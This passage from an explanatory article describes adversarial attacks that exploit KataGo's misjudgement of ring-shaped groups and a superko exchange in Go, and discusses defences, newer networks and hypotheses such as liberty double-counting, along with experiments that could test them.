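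Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule called *superko*, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that capture illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games this way against a December 2023 network at 512 visits. The network misjudged the exchange even though the search applies superko correctly and the network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids. More search reduced this attack's success faster than it did for the ring attacks, probably because the consequences appear within a few moves.

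### Newer networks

KataGo has continued to train. According to its site, volunteers had contributed about 92.8 million training games by spring 2026, and the network with the highest reliable rating dated from March of that year. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks. If all the networks misjudge rings but none tries to exploit the mistake, the mistake will hardly affect the ratings.

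KataGo also released transformer-based networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that offers computer analysis of Go games, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither KataGo's site nor AI Sensei's gives results against ring attacks. The new networks may do better than the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, particularly if they were trained on the added ring positions. But testing whether they are secure would require training a new adversary against them.

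In the edited podcast interview that Go Magic published, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in length, liberties, eye size and the groups they fight, and he expects there will always be some combination of these that the network gets wrong.

### Rare positions or a wrong method of counting

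In a forum discussion titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because it learns to judge a group roughly by following it in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network would go round again and count the same liberties two or three times.

Suppose the ring has five liberties and the group inside it has seven, and each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first. The ring should lose, but if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets ten and judges the ring safe. Wu calls this account an oversimplification but estimates that such a method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

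There is some evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Breaking the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded usually corrects KataGo's judgement. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show roughly where the network handles rings, but not that it counts liberties twice.

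The network may have learned the wrong method of counting because it lacked data, since both the wrong method and the right one fit nearly every training position. Training on more varied ring positions might lead it to the right method, or it might only learn more exceptions to the wrong one.

The defences do not settle this. Adding a small share of ring positions to the training data corrected most of the known mistakes, which suggests that the data had been too thin. The continued success of new versions of the attack suggests that the network had not learned a general rule, but a few rounds of attack and defence may have covered too few of the many kinds of ring.

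The vision transformer's failure is evidence that convolution is not the only cause. Wu had thought convolution a plausible cause because it passes information from neighbour to neighbour, which suits counting along a group. Tseng and colleagues now regard self-play as a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions with rings. Their transformer learned from its own self-play games, where rings were presumably also rare, so it could have learned the same faulty method for lack of data. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the data from that of the network's design.

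A cleaner experiment would train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, vary the number and form of the rings in those games, and hold out some ring lengths and kinds of inner group. If both networks' errors on the held-out kinds fell towards zero as the training rings became more varied, poor coverage would be the better explanation. If one network kept failing where the other succeeded, the fault would lie in how that network represents groups. One suggestion from the forum discussion is to get natural examples by training on a board whose opposite edges join, where rings form more often.

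Researchers could also test Wu's account directly by looking for a liberty count inside the network. They would expect to find a count of ten or more for the ring with five liberties. If changing that count to five also corrected the value function's estimate, as editing the taxi network's position changed its next turn, that would be good evidence that double counting causes the mistake.
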